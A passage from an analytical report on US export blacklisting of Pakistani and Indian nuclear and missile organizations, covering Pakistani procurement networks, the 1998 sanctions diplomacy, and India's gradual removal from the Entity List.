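The listings did not visibly slow Pakistan's nuclear and missile programs. Pakistan got its most important inputs, such as centrifuge designs and missile technology, from Europe, China and North Korea, so the United States had little to withhold. American companies sold ordinary parts such as connectors, capacitors and heaters, and Pakistani buyers kept getting these through small trading companies. The Commerce Department responded by listing the trading companies too, and the number of Pakistani entries on its list grew from 20 in October 2001 to 162 in November 2024.

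### A list of middlemen

After October 2001, 12 of the 20 entries on Pakistan's list were companies, such as Prime International, Unique Technical Promoters, and Orient Importers and Exporters, while India's list named only state bodies.

These entries were hard for exporters to use because the Commerce Department gave only "Islamabad" as the address for seven of the 12 companies and no location for the other five. An American seller with an order from a "Prime International" in Dubai could not tell from the list whether this was the same firm. According to *Parastatal and Private Entities Involved in Nuclear or Missile Activities* (2000), a web page by the Federation of American Scientists, many of the listed bodies were hard to identify or poorly documented in public sources.

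Commerce still had a good reason to list such firms. Laboratories that suppliers distrust have to order through intermediaries, as Pakistan's had done since the 1970s.

### Where the key inputs came from

American aid and arms sales to Pakistan had stopped in October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that the country had no nuclear device. The United States also withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had already paid for. Licensed civilian sales to the organizations that the Commerce Department later listed totaled only about $400,000 in the two years before the blacklist.

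Pakistan's uranium program began with centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took home from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan had worked there for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. He also knew which firms made the parts. He then ran the laboratory at Kahuta that later carried his name. His agents bought components from European companies, often before governments controlled their export.

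China supplied other parts. In 1996 American officials disclosed that a Chinese state company had sold the Kahuta laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets, which support the spinning rotor of a centrifuge. That May China pledged not to help nuclear plants that were closed to international inspectors.

Khan also used his suppliers to sell to other countries, and the evidence for this is unusually good. In October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons program and let inspectors see what it had bought. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 to passing on nuclear technology. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time, wrote in his memoir that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges.

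Khan's supply network also shows how limited the listing's reach was. Khan Research Laboratories had been on the Entity List since June 1997, and Khan ran it until March 2001. For almost four years, the head of a listed laboratory was also running a supply network, which continued for more than two years after he left the job. The network had its hub in Dubai and a workshop in Malaysia, and neither needed an American license to trade with Europeans.

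Pakistan's missile program relied on China for solid-fuel technology and on North Korea for liquid-fuel technology. The Ghauri, a liquid-fuel missile that Khan's laboratory first tested in April 1998, closely resembles North Korea's Nodong. Within two weeks of the test, the State Department sanctioned the laboratory and a North Korean trading company for missile transfers. In September 2001 it sanctioned the National Development Complex, which makes the solid-fuel Shaheen missiles, and a Chinese company, also for missile transfers. The department does not publish the intelligence behind such decisions. Pakistan has usually described its missiles as its own work, but Musharraf acknowledged in his memoir that it had bought missiles and missile technology from North Korea for cash. Pakistan has made no comparable admission about China.

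Chinese help seems to have continued, at least from private companies. IndraStra Global's *US Imposes Sanctions on Pakistan’s Ballistic Missile Entities* (2024) identifies the truck that launches the Shaheen-III as a Chinese design. In March 2025 Commerce listed a Chinese trading company, Zibo Topred, for contributing to Pakistani nuclear work that is not under international inspection.

### Missiles, reactors and warheads since 1998

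Pakistan's nuclear and missile programs steadily produced new weapons while the weapons' makers were on the list, except for the cruise missile, which appeared before the Commerce Department had listed its makers.

| Missile | First test | Range Pakistan announced |
|---|---|---|
| Ghauri | April 1998 | 1,500 km |
| Shaheen-I | April 1999 | 750 km |
| Shaheen-II | March 2004 | about 2,000 km |
| Babur (cruise missile) | August 2005 | 500 km |
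| Shaheen-III | March 2015 | 2,750 km |
| Ababeel (designed for several warheads) | January 2017 | 2,200 km |

Pakistan also began making plutonium, which makes lighter warheads easier to build. It started one reactor at Khushab, in Punjab, in 1998 and had added three more by about 2015, which outside analysts followed in satellite photographs. Each is thought to have a thermal power of 40 to 50 megawatts, enough to make plutonium for two or so warheads a year. All four are closed to international inspectors. From October 2001 the atomic energy commission's entry on the list covered every Pakistani reactor as a category, so American suppliers needed a license to sell the site equipment such as pumps while Pakistan built most of this capacity.

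The Federation of American Scientists estimated Pakistan's arsenal at 90–110 warheads in 2011 and at about 170 in both 2023 and 2025. The reactors have kept running, so the estimate may have stayed the same after 2023 only because the analysts had no new information.

Over roughly the same period, the Federation's estimate for India rose from 80–100 warheads to 172. The two arsenals stayed almost level, even though the United States was easing its restrictions on India and listing more Pakistani organizations. If the listings had slowed Pakistan much, a gap would probably have opened over a decade, so their effect is unlikely to have been large. This is weak evidence, because each country builds partly in response to the other and Pakistan might have built faster without the listings.

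### From 20 entries to 162

The legal standard for listing loosened after 2001. In 1998 Commerce had to connect a buyer with nuclear or missile activities. By 2014 it could list anyone whose activities were contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or who posed a significant risk of becoming involved in such activities. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who is listed. It needs only a majority vote to add a name but a unanimous vote to remove one.

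Commerce gave its reasons as it added each batch of names. These are six of the larger or better documented batches.

| Date | Pakistani entries added | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 9 | Buying for the cruise missile program (6) and the atomic energy commission (1); links to Syria (2) |
| December 2016 | 7 | NESCOM, a state weapons body, three of its subsidiaries and three companies; no detailed reason |
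| November 2021 | 11 | Nuclear work outside inspection and ballistic missiles, among others |
| June 2022 | 3 | Risk of diverting goods to nuclear or missile use |
| October 2024 | 16 | Front companies and agents for the cruise missile program (9); ballistic missiles (7) |
| March 2025 | 19 | Nuclear work outside inspection (12); ballistic missiles (7) |

The first five batches add up to 46 names, about a third of the growth from 20 to 162. The total of 162, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Exports to Pakistan to Address Diversion Concerns* (2024), is also higher than the number of weapons suppliers, because it includes people as well as organizations and some entries unrelated to Pakistan's weapons. For example, two of the 2014 additions were aviation companies that Commerce accused of supporting flights to Syria.

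The rules for newly listed buyers also became harsher. In 2001 every Pakistani entry carried a presumption of approval for ordinary EAR99 goods, but most names in the later batches carry a presumption of denial for everything. The atomic energy commission's entry, which covered the missile maker National Development Complex, still had the milder terms in January 2020. A Lahore trading firm that Commerce had listed in 2016 therefore faced a stricter policy than the Complex did.

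### Listing the fronts for a cruise missile

The best documented case of listing and replacement is the Advanced Engineering Research Organization (AERO), near Taxila in northern Pakistan. AERO buys parts for the Air Weapons Complex, the state body responsible for the country's cruise missiles and military drones. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition and Modification of Certain Persons on the Entity List* (2014), AERO had used intermediaries since 2010 to hide the final recipients of goods from American exporters.

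In September 2014 Commerce listed AERO along with eight of these intermediaries. Five were in Pakistan, and the other three were in Singapore, Australia and China. The one in China also had a Hong Kong address. One of the Pakistani firms, LT Engineering and Trade Services, gave an address in Lub Thatoo, the same locality as AERO. Commerce said in the same rule that AERO was buying for the Air Weapons Complex, but it did not list the complex until December 2016, 11 years after the Babur first flew.

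AERO found other suppliers. By June 2015, nine months after its listing, it was sending requests for parts to Business World, a company in Rawalpindi whose owner, Muhammad Kamran Wali, had already been buying for the atomic energy commission. His father and brother handled payments from Canada, and two associates ran companies in Hong Kong and Britain. A Commerce Department order in the Federal Register (2020) describes how the purchases worked.

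In July 2015 AERO asked Business World for electronics made by a Pennsylvania company. In March 2016 Business World ordered them from its British associate, and in October a West Virginia company bought them for $4,370. To the manufacturer, this looked like a domestic sale, which needs no export license. The parts then went to a Hong Kong firm calling itself Transcool Auto Air Conditioning Products, and from there toward Pakistan.

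For another order, a Business World affiliate in Hong Kong bought electronic connectors from a Las Vegas company, and Wali's brother in Canada paid the $9,846 bill with his credit card. For a separate order, Wali told an American manufacturer that its products were for MRI rooms in Pakistani hospitals, when the real customer was a workshop of the atomic energy commission. Investigators identified the buyers by matching paperwork. One American invoice listed 27 items with the same part numbers and quantities, in the same sequence, as an AERO purchase order.

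A grand jury in New Hampshire charged the five men, and prosecutors unsealed the case in January 2020. *US Charges 5 Over Illegal Exports for Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Farivar, 2020) reported that the indictment covered 38 exports from 29 American companies between September 2014 and October 2019. All five were still at large when Commerce barred them and their companies from American exports for 180 days.

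Commerce thought AERO was still buying. In October 2024, ten years after the first listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024) listed nine more fronts and agents for AERO, five of them individuals. Two of the individuals and a company called Combine Communications shared a fourth-floor suite in a Lahore shopping district.

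This record doesn't prove that any company took over from another. Commerce never linked Business World to the eight firms it listed in 2014, and some of the nine parties it listed in 2024 may have been buying for AERO all along. The 2014 rule describes a clearer case in Hong Kong, though the customers were in China rather than Pakistan. Commerce had listed an electronics dealer, Hang Tat, and its owner in October 2011. The owner renamed the company Channel Rich and then Fortune Source, and two employees told American suppliers about each change. Commerce took almost three years to list the new names.

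Commerce expects this sort of behavior. It publishes listings without advance notice and explained why in its rule for the 2016 batch, in the Federal Register (2016): a warning would give buyers a reason to stock up, or to set up new aliases and change addresses. Buyers can still do these things the day after publication.

### Wider controls and heavier sanctions

In November 2024 Commerce began requiring a license to export six classes of goods on the Commerce Control List to any buyer in Pakistan, listed or not. They include particle accelerators, oscilloscopes, magnetometers, spectrometers, and certain pumps, pipes and valves. Until then an unlisted Pakistani buyer could import these goods without a license, unless the catch-all control applied. Commerce explained in the Federal Register that listed organizations and their front companies had been seeking these items. It had previously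 controlled exports of some of them to Pakistan on nuclear grounds.

The new rule was much milder than the country-wide denial of 1998. Officials decide applications case by case and refuse those in which they see an unacceptable risk of diversion. The bureau expected only 55 more applications a year, so the cost to American exporters should be small. Less sensibly, the rule also affects the power reactors at Chashma and Karachi, which are open to IAEA inspectors but fall under the atomic energy commission's entry. The bureau noted that suppliers therefore could not use the usual license exception to send the affected equipment there for the inspectors' work.

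A few weeks later, on December 18, 2024, the State Department sanctioned the National Development Complex and three private suppliers under an executive order against weapons proliferators (Miller, 2024, *U.S. Announces Additional Sanctions On Entities Contributing To Pakistan’s Ballistic Missile Program*). These sanctions go further than an Entity List entry. They freeze any property the target has in the United States and bar Americans from doing any business with it, according to Reuters' *US imposes more sanctions over Pakistan's missile program* (2024). One of the three suppliers, Rockside Enterprise, had been on the Entity List for only two months.

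The sanctions probably had little added effect on the complex itself. It had already been under an American license requirement for more than 20 years, and a state missile maker is unlikely to keep money in New York. The sanctions may matter more to the private suppliers, who need foreign banks to pay for imports.

Pakistan's foreign ministry called the sanctions discriminatory, accused Washington of double standards for waiving license requirements for other countries, and said earlier sanctions had rested on "mere doubts and suspicion", according to ABC News' *Pakistan denounces US sanctions on its missile program as biased*. Commerce's short public reasons make that last complaint hard to answer. The Federal Register's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) says the 19 companies listed in March 2025 contributed to nuclear work outside inspection or to ballistic missiles,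 but not what any of them bought. More detail is public in the AERO case, largely because there was a criminal investigation. *U.S. Sanctions on Pakistani Entities* (2024), a policy brief from the Islamabad think tank IPRI, stated that Pakistan remained committed to advancing its strategic capabilities despite the sanctions.

The March 2025 batch would have brought the Pakistani total to 181 if Commerce had removed nobody in the meantime. Commerce added nobody from any country between October 2025 and November 23, 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). *US sanctions Pakistani defence firm CEO* (IANS, 2026) reported that the Treasury sanctioned the head of a Pakistani defense company, Cavalier Group, and three related businesses in September 2026, but for allegedly helping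 Iran to buy and distribute weapons.

### Failure, or a lasting cost?

One could read the list's growth as evidence that it failed. On this reading, when Commerce names a company, the buyer finds another, and the missile program continues. The November 2024 rule, issued by Commerce, which also runs the list, supports this view. Commerce would not have needed to control oscilloscopes for the whole country if naming buyers had stopped them from getting oscilloscopes.

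The opposite argument is that every name added to the blacklist makes the next purchase slower and riskier. The AERO orders offer some support for this. The connectors AERO requested in June 2015 left Hong Kong for Pakistan in March 2017, 21 months later. The Pennsylvania electronics, requested in July 2015, had got only as far as a Hong Kong invoice by December 2016. Each order passed through several companies, each of which presumably took a cut. AERO also asked for American parts by part number, which suggests its engineers had designed around them and could not easily accept a substitute. If so, a missing $4,370 order could hold up equipment worth far more.

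But some of that delay would have happened anyway, since state buyers with formal tenders are slow even when they buy legally. Nobody has published what the middlemen charged. Investigators reconstructed orders that went through, so the record contains little about the listing's real successes, which would be the parts that AERO asked for and never got.

The listing helped indirectly to expose the network. Investigators traced the orders through emails and shipping records. But because AERO and the atomic energy commission were listed, selling them a box of connectors without a license was a violation, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the connectors went into a missile. This gave the United States a case against five men and a reason to warn exporters about their companies. It did not lead to an arrest at the time, and in September 2019 a Hong Kong affiliate of Business World was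 still asking an American supplier for more of the heaters it had bought for the atomic energy commission in 2016.

The order was for 125 cartridge heaters at a price of $1,557.50. If they were EAR99, as simple heaters usually are, an honest application to sell them to the atomic energy commission would have started with a presumption of approval. Business World hid the customer anyway, perhaps because it expected a refusal or thought the supplier would not bother with a license for so small a sale. The license requirement thus had an effect the United States may not have intended, pushing a purchase that officials might well have approved into a channel where they could not see it.

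The evidence suggests that the listings were a small, lasting hindrance to Pakistan's programs, rather than a blockade or a complete failure. Buying American parts through middlemen took months longer and exposed the middlemen's owners to prosecution abroad. But Pakistan still built three plutonium reactors and tested several new types of missile while its main laboratories were listed. We can learn little from the number of names on the list about which parts never arrived.

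## Did India or Pakistan change policy under the pressure?

There is little sign that either government changed its nuclear policy because of the sanctions, and none that it did so because of the Entity List. Both stopped testing, but they had announced this before the United States published its demands. Neither signed the test-ban treaty, and both kept making material for warheads and testing missiles to carry them. The United States still lifted the test sanctions within three and a half years, mainly to help American farmers and companies, build closer ties with India and, in the end, secure Pakistan's help after September 11.

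### What the United States asked for

The State Department published its goals on June 18, 1998, along with the details of the sanctions. Rediff's *The text of the statement* (1998) reproduces them. The department wanted both governments to stop testing and sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty "immediately and without conditions". The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. The department also wanted them to stop producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs. The table lists all seven demands and the outcome of each.

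| Demand | By the end of 2001 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| No more nuclear tests | Neither tested again | Neither has tested |
| Sign the test-ban treaty | Neither signed | Neither has signed |
| No deployment or testing of missiles or nuclear weapons | Both tested new ballistic missiles in April 1999 | Both field nuclear-capable missiles |
| Stop making fissile material for weapons | Both continued | Both continue |
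| Join talks on a treaty to end such production | Both agreed in mid-1998, but the talks stalled | Pakistan has blocked them since 2009 |
| Formalize limits on their own sensitive exports | Promises and expert meetings, while A. Q. Khan's network was still selling centrifuges | Pakistan passed a law in 2004 and India in 2005 |
| Reduce tensions, including over Kashmir | Talks, then fighting at Kargil in 1999 and a troop buildup in December 2001 | Repeated crises, including four days of fighting in May 2025 |

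The sanctions had little to do with the testing moratoriums. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration told India after its May 11 tests that it could avoid sanctions by disavowing further tests and deployment. India set off two more devices two days later, said that its planned series was over, and then declared a moratorium. It had reportedly prepared one more device for May 13 but pulled it out, largely for political reasons, so foreign anger may have prevented one explosion. Pakistan also declared a moratorium after its own tests, and both countries had already stopped testing by the time the State Department asked them to.

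The best example of a concession in return for relief is in the fifth row. In late July 1998 Pakistan agreed to join the talks on fissile material, and the Congressional Research Service noted reports that it did so because the United States had just said it would not block IMF aid. In return for not blocking loans that Pakistan badly needed, the United States got a promise to attend negotiations that have still produced no treaty.

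Both countries passed their export laws after the United States had waived the test sanctions, Pakistan in the year Khan confessed and India while it was seeking American nuclear cooperation.

### Fourteen meetings

Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, led the negotiations for the United States. His Indian counterpart was Jaswant Singh, a close adviser to Prime Minister Vajpayee who later became foreign minister. They met 14 times in seven countries between June 1998 and September 2000, according to Brookings' page for Talbott's memoir, *Engaging India*. Talbott held separate talks with Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad.

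Singh made a substantial offer early on, which Talbott recorded in *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh* (1998), dated July 13. India would formally pledge not to test again, deposit the pledge with the United Nations, and then ratify the test-ban treaty by October 1999. Singh wanted the pledge to come first so that Indians would get used to it before the treaty went to parliament. The pledge would not depend on Pakistan doing the same.

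Talbott thought it significant that Singh had attached no conditions. The two had agreed that India would do nothing it could not justify by its own view of its security, and that the United States would not ask it to. This made the talks friendlier but ruled out a simple trade of sanctions relief for restraint. In November the Congressional Research Service reported that India and Pakistan had declined to discuss such trades.

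The American demands soon became milder. In *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh (Draft)* (1998), written in early August, Talbott asked for four things:

- **Testing:** a public commitment to sign and ratify the treaty by September 1999.
- **Fissile material:** a halt in production, perhaps for six months at first, which India could reconsider if its neighbors did not follow.
- **Missiles:** no more than two types of nuclear-capable missile, in limited numbers, with the warheads kept apart from them.
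- **Exports:** a public statement that India would adopt the control lists of the main supplier groups, and an end to its campaign against those groups.

In June the State Department wanted no missile tests at all, but less than seven weeks later Talbott was willing to accept "a measured pace" of flight-testing. He compared the four requests to the legs of an elephant, which needs all of them to walk. After the seventh round, in Rome that November, he wrote to Singh that some Indians seemed to think two were enough, the test ban and export controls. India would give up the least by accepting those two, since it had finished its tests and had not been selling nuclear technology.

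The Indian government was also too weak to agree to much. Singh told Talbott privately in Rome that the government was "mired in a combination of stubbornness, resentment, confusion, division and weakness", according to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024), which draws on Talbott's declassified papers. The Congress Party was accusing Vajpayee's party of going soft on the treaty, and nationalists within his party were trying to undermine Singh.

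The main incentive Talbott offered India was a visit by President Clinton, which the White House had hoped to arrange for November 1998. He told Singh that the trip depended on progress on all four requests. In the summer of 1999, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and seized heights near the Indian town of Kargil. Clinton pressed Pakistan to withdraw, which did more to build India's trust in the United States than the talks had. That October the US Senate voted against ratifying the test-ban treaty, so Talbott was asking India to accept a treaty that his own country had rejected. Clinton went to India in March 2000, although India had met none of the four requests.

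Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, doubted that India had ever been serious. His review of the memoir, also titled *Engaging India*, grants that Singh may have acted in good faith, as Talbott believed, but suggests that he may instead have been under instructions to "tempt but temporize". India could not cap its fissile material before deciding how many weapons it needed against China as well as Pakistan. But July's detailed plan for ratification was elaborate for a stalling tactic. A plausible explanation is that Singh meant the offer but could not get his colleagues to accept it. The Washington Monthly quoted Talbott as conceding that Singh "came closer to achieving his objective".

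### How the pressure went away

Congress began looking for ways to ease the sanctions almost immediately. On June 26, 1998, eight days after the administration published the details of the sanctions, the Senate set up an 18-member task force to review them, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Wrestles With South Asia Sanctions As Talbott Leads Diplomatic Follow-up* (1998). The exemption for food credits became law less than three weeks later, in time for the Pakistani wheat tender.

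On July 13 Karl Inderfurth, the State Department's head of South Asian affairs, asked the Senate for power to waive all the sanctions, to be used only if India and Pakistan made "substantial progress". The waiver law that Congress passed in October, proposed by Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas, set no conditions for India or Pakistan to meet. It did not cover export controls, so the administration could waive the financial sanctions without any concessions from either country, but could not offer to lift the country-wide denial of nuclear and missile goods in return for concessions.

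Clinton used the new power on November 7. The White House said he was responding to "positive steps" by both countries: their test moratoriums, their prime ministers' statements at the United Nations that they were prepared to join the treaty, and some movement on export controls. The Congressional Research Service thought both governments had probably concluded that Congress cared more about American exports than about strengthening Clinton's negotiating position. That was a reasonable conclusion, given the wheat law.

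*Feasible deals with India and Pakistan after the nuclear tests*, published in the journal Asian Survey in December 1998, examined three ways the bargaining might end. The United States might lift the economic sanctions in return for signatures on the test-ban treaty. It might settle for less, such as cooperation with the treaty's organization and more open export controls. Or American companies might gradually weaken the sanctions without any real agreement. The third came closest to what happened, although business was only part of the reason.

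In October 1999, the same month that the Senate rejected the treaty, Congress gave the president permanent power to waive all the test sanctions, including those on arms and technology. In the same law, it called for a narrower Entity List. Clinton quickly waived the non-military sanctions on India. For Pakistan, where General Musharraf had just seized power, he waived only the sanctions on farm credits and bank lending, according to the Congressional Research Service.

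President Bush lifted the remaining sanctions on September 22, 2001, but he had been preparing to lift those on India before the September 11 attacks. His administration had hinted at it for months, and Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage visited India in May and August to promote closer relations. Officials had acknowledged for several weeks that the sanctions on India would be lifted, according to Wagner's *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan*, in the Arms Control Association's magazine. They had not decided what to do about Pakistan and preferred to lift the sanctions on both countries together. The attacks settled that question because the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan.

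In his formal order, *Waiver of Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001), Bush certified only that keeping the sanctions on arms and technology would not serve American national security. The order does not mention the test-ban treaty, fissile material or any other step by either government. India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, welcomed the waiver but said that, apart from some defense supplies, the sanctions "had no meaning" for the Indian economy. He had good reason to play them down, but most of the financial sanctions had been gone for nearly three years.

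### Were the listings a bargaining chip?

The Entity List was in one respect the administration's best bargaining chip, because Commerce could shorten it without Congress. Talbott could have offered, for example, to drop the Tata Institute if India signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

There is no sign that Talbott ever made such an offer. In the August draft he told Singh that sanctions were "a new fact of life" and that the government was "obliged" to compile an entity list. He added that naming the organizations would harm trade less than leaving exporters to guess. Three months later the Commerce Department called the same listings discretionary. If Singh believed Talbott, he had no reason to offer anything in return for removing them.

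The timing was also poor for bargaining. On November 7 the United States restored the financial support that India had most reason to want. On November 19, the week that Talbott was due to meet Singh in Rome, Commerce published the blacklist. A negotiator would normally impose the new penalty first and then offer to lift it. The most likely explanation is that Commerce was finishing, on its own schedule, a job it had announced in June.

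The Commerce Department cited no Indian concession when it shortened the Indian list in March 2000, just before Clinton's visit, though the move may have served as a friendly gesture. It also eased its terms for Pakistan, less than a year after the Kargil conflict.

### Signal or penalty?

The first aim in the June statement was to send a "strong message to would-be nuclear testers". Talbott, the chief American negotiator, gave three reasons for the sanctions in *U.S. Diplomacy in South Asia* (1998), a speech on November 12, a week before the blacklist came out. The law required them, they would discourage other countries from testing, and they kept faith with countries that could have built nuclear weapons and had chosen not to. He also said that the United States was "under no illusions" that either India or Pakistan would restrain its programs under duress.

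The listings added little to the rest of the package as a signal to other governments. A country thinking of testing would worry more about losing World Bank loans and foreign investors than about whether its food laboratory could buy American pumps. Only North Korea has tested since 1998, starting in 2006, and Morrow and Carriere had argued in 1999 that the threat of sanctions was irrelevant to a country already so isolated. No country with close economic ties to the United States has tested, which is consistent with the threat working but also with none of them wanting to test.

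Inderfurth told a House subcommittee on June 18 that the purpose of the sanctions was to influence both governments, "not simply to punish for punishment's sake" (House Committee on International Relations, *India-Pakistan Nuclear Proliferation*, 1998). But nobody offered to remove the listings in exchange for concessions, so in practice they served mostly as a badly aimed penalty.

On a more generous reading, the list was meant only to keep American goods out of weapons programs. In September 1998 Richard Haass and Morton Halperin, two former National Security Council officials, recommended a similar approach in Brookings' *Our Misguided South Asia Nuclear Policy*. They wanted Congress to let the president drop most of the sanctions and keep only those that blocked nuclear and missile technology. The administration did roughly that in November, though it listed far more than that purpose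 required. If so, the list should be judged by whether it slowed the programs rather than whether it changed either country's policy, and it barely slowed them.

### Threatening sanctions and carrying them out

Inderfurth also told the subcommittee that the Glenn Amendment sanctions were "meant primarily as a deterrent" and that the administration had hoped never to use them. The threat of sanctions can influence a government that is still deciding whether to test, but imposing them after a test cannot take away the data its scientists gathered or the public acclaim its leaders won. The United States carries out the threat mainly so that the next government considering a test will believe it.

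The threat of sanctions had just failed twice, first with India and then with Pakistan. The sanctions were written into law, and Doug Bereuter, the subcommittee's chairman, pointed out that both countries had known they would face them. Pakistan had also seen the United States impose them on India two weeks before its own tests, and Talbott had offered Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif large amounts of aid not to test. Sharif told him that domestic pressure was "mounting by the hour". The threat may have made testing more popular. Lavoy, a Pentagon official who worked on counterproliferation, wrote in 1999 that defying it had spurred nationalist fervor in both countries.

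Morrow and Carriere answered that the threat might still have delayed both countries' tests by many years. There is some evidence for this in India's case. In late 1995 American officials detected preparations for a test, and Prime Minister Narasimha Rao reportedly backed away after they intervened. The Congressional Research Service instead concluded from the episode that the decisive change was the election of a party that had long wanted the bomb. The two explanations are compatible, because a threat can stop a prime minister who has doubts, as Rao may have had, yet fail to deter one who has campaigned on testing.

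Morrow and Carriere declined to judge whether carrying out the sanctions changed policy, because the United States had eased them too quickly to provide a good test. This caution matters most for Pakistan, since India had much less to fear from waiting out the sanctions. In September 1998, with his government close to default, Sharif told the United Nations that Pakistan would adhere to the treaty but expected the sanctions to be lifted. A few more months without IMF money might have led Pakistan to sign, but might also have caused a collapse, and the CIA had reportedly warned that Pakistan's money troubles could lead it to sell nuclear technology.

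But Krepon notes that India expected the sanctions to fade, and they soon did. If a government can foresee that American wheat farmers will get an exemption within two months, the threat is weak from the start. This is why Morrow and Carriere wanted the sanctions to stay automatic, with no waiver unless Congress passed a new law.

The amendment's history supports their concern. Leonard Weiss, a former aide to Senator Glenn, explained that Congress allowed no waiver in the 1981 version because it feared that President Reagan would excuse a Pakistani test. Reagan needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Congress later granted the waiver power, and in 2001 Bush used it for Pakistan because of another war in Afghanistan.

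The caution about early easing applies much less to the Entity List, because its harshest terms outlasted most of the financial sanctions and it covered BARC until 2025. The list was tested fairly as a way of changing policy and failed, though the pressure it exerted was always small.

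## How did India get off the list?

The United States removed India's organizations from the list in four steps between September 2004 and January 2025, each announced beforehand by a president or his national security adviser. In return, India tightened its export controls, agreed to American checks on some buyers and opened its civil reactors to international inspectors. It gave up little in its weapons program beyond one old plutonium reactor. The United States had stopped insisting on more, and mainly wanted a partner in Asia and a customer for its technology.

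Four Indian entries remained on the list after October 2001: the missile maker Bharat Dynamics, four DRDO laboratories, ISRO's headquarters with seven of its centers, and the Department of Atomic Energy's laboratories and plants.

| Date | Who came off | What India gave or promised | What Washington wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2004 | ISRO's headquarters | American checks on how buyers used licensed goods | High-technology trade, cooperation in space |
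| August 2005 | Reactors at Tarapur, Rajasthan and Kudankulam; three ISRO centers | An export-control law | A long-term partner in Asia |
| January 2011 | Four ISRO centers, four DRDO laboratories, Bharat Dynamics | To adopt the rules of the four main supplier groups | Space and defense business, jobs |
| January 2025 | BARC, the Indira Gandhi Centre, Indian Rare Earths | Nothing new that Commerce named | Critical minerals, joint energy research |

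### Headquarters first

President Bush and Prime Minister Vajpayee committed their countries to a "strategic partnership" in November 2001, but the list's Indian entries did not change for almost three years. In January 2004 Bush announced the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, a plan for reciprocal moves on space, high-technology trade, missile defense and nuclear safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *India* (2004), a rule of September 22, carried out the first three American moves. It removed ISRO's headquarters from the list, ended the license requirement for most ordinary goods going to ISRO's seven listed centers, and eased sales to two nuclear power stations.

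The third move was the first to list reactors under international inspection separately. In December 2001, the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (2001) had covered every Indian reactor, inspected or not. The 2004 rule put the four reactors under IAEA safeguards, two at Tarapur and two in Rajasthan, in their own entry. Officials would now presume approval for most goods meant for those reactors' "balance of plant", the part of a power station that turns heat into electricity. According to the US Department of Commerce, this covered turbines, transformers, desktop computers and fire alarms. As first printed, the rule gave the presumption only to EAR99 goods, which already had it, so the department published a correction a week later.

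The rule referred to "reciprocal steps" but listed only the American ones. India's clearest contribution that month was an agreement that let American officials visit Indian buyers before licenses were granted and after goods were shipped. The agreement seems to have placed little burden on India. The defense minister told parliament in August 2011 that there had been very few visits and none since 2009, according to the Lok Sabha's *DRDO in Entity List of USA* (2011).

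### Six more in 2005

India passed its export-control law in 2005, and on July 18 of that year Bush and the new prime minister, Manmohan Singh, declared the plan complete. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of License Requirements for Exports and Reexports to India* (2005) removed six names from the list.

Three of the removals were for nuclear facilities: the inspected pairs of reactors at Tarapur and Rajasthan, and a pair under construction at Kudankulam, which India had agreed to put under safeguards when they were finished. None of these commitments was new. India had accepted inspectors at Tarapur and Rajasthan decades earlier, as a condition of buying the reactors from the United States and Canada. Commerce removed Kudankulam by adding an exception to its entry for uninspected reactors. It misspelled the name as "Kundankulam" and had not corrected it by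 2025.

The other three organizations removed were ISRO's tracking network, its center for satellite equipment in Ahmedabad, and its guidance instruments unit. The first two are easy to see as civilian. But guidance instruments are among the rocket parts most important to a missile, and the bureau did not explain why it removed that unit while keeping ISRO's launch site on the list for another five years.

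The other half of the rule mattered more to most Indian buyers. The Commerce Department stopped requiring licenses to send India goods that the United States controlled for nuclear reasons but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not. Organizations still on the list were excluded from this change. The department expected 150 to 200 fewer license applications a year.

### The civil nuclear agreement

On the same day in July 2005, Bush and Singh announced a much larger deal. India would divide its nuclear plants into civil and military ones, let the IAEA inspect the civil ones, and keep its moratorium on testing. The United States would change its own law and persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let its members sell India uranium and reactors, even though some Indian plants would stay closed to inspectors. India's plan listed as civil 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building. The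 group granted this exemption in 2008, and the two governments signed their agreement that year.

The agreement made a narrower Entity List possible, though it did not itself remove any organization. India had to declare its civil plants to the IAEA, which publishes the list of plants on its website. American exporters can therefore check whether a reactor is open to inspectors, and the Commerce Department can restrict the closed reactors as a category without restricting everything the Department of Atomic Energy owns. No one could have separated the two groups as clearly in 1998.

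### Nine removals and a new country group

In a joint statement of November 8, 2010, President Obama and Prime Minister Singh agreed to remove India's remaining space and defense bodies from the list. The United States said it would support Indian membership of the four groups that coordinate export controls: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Australia Group for chemical and biological goods, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for arms and related technology. India would move toward adopting all four groups' rules. It joined the last three between 2016 and 2018, but China and some other members kept it out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

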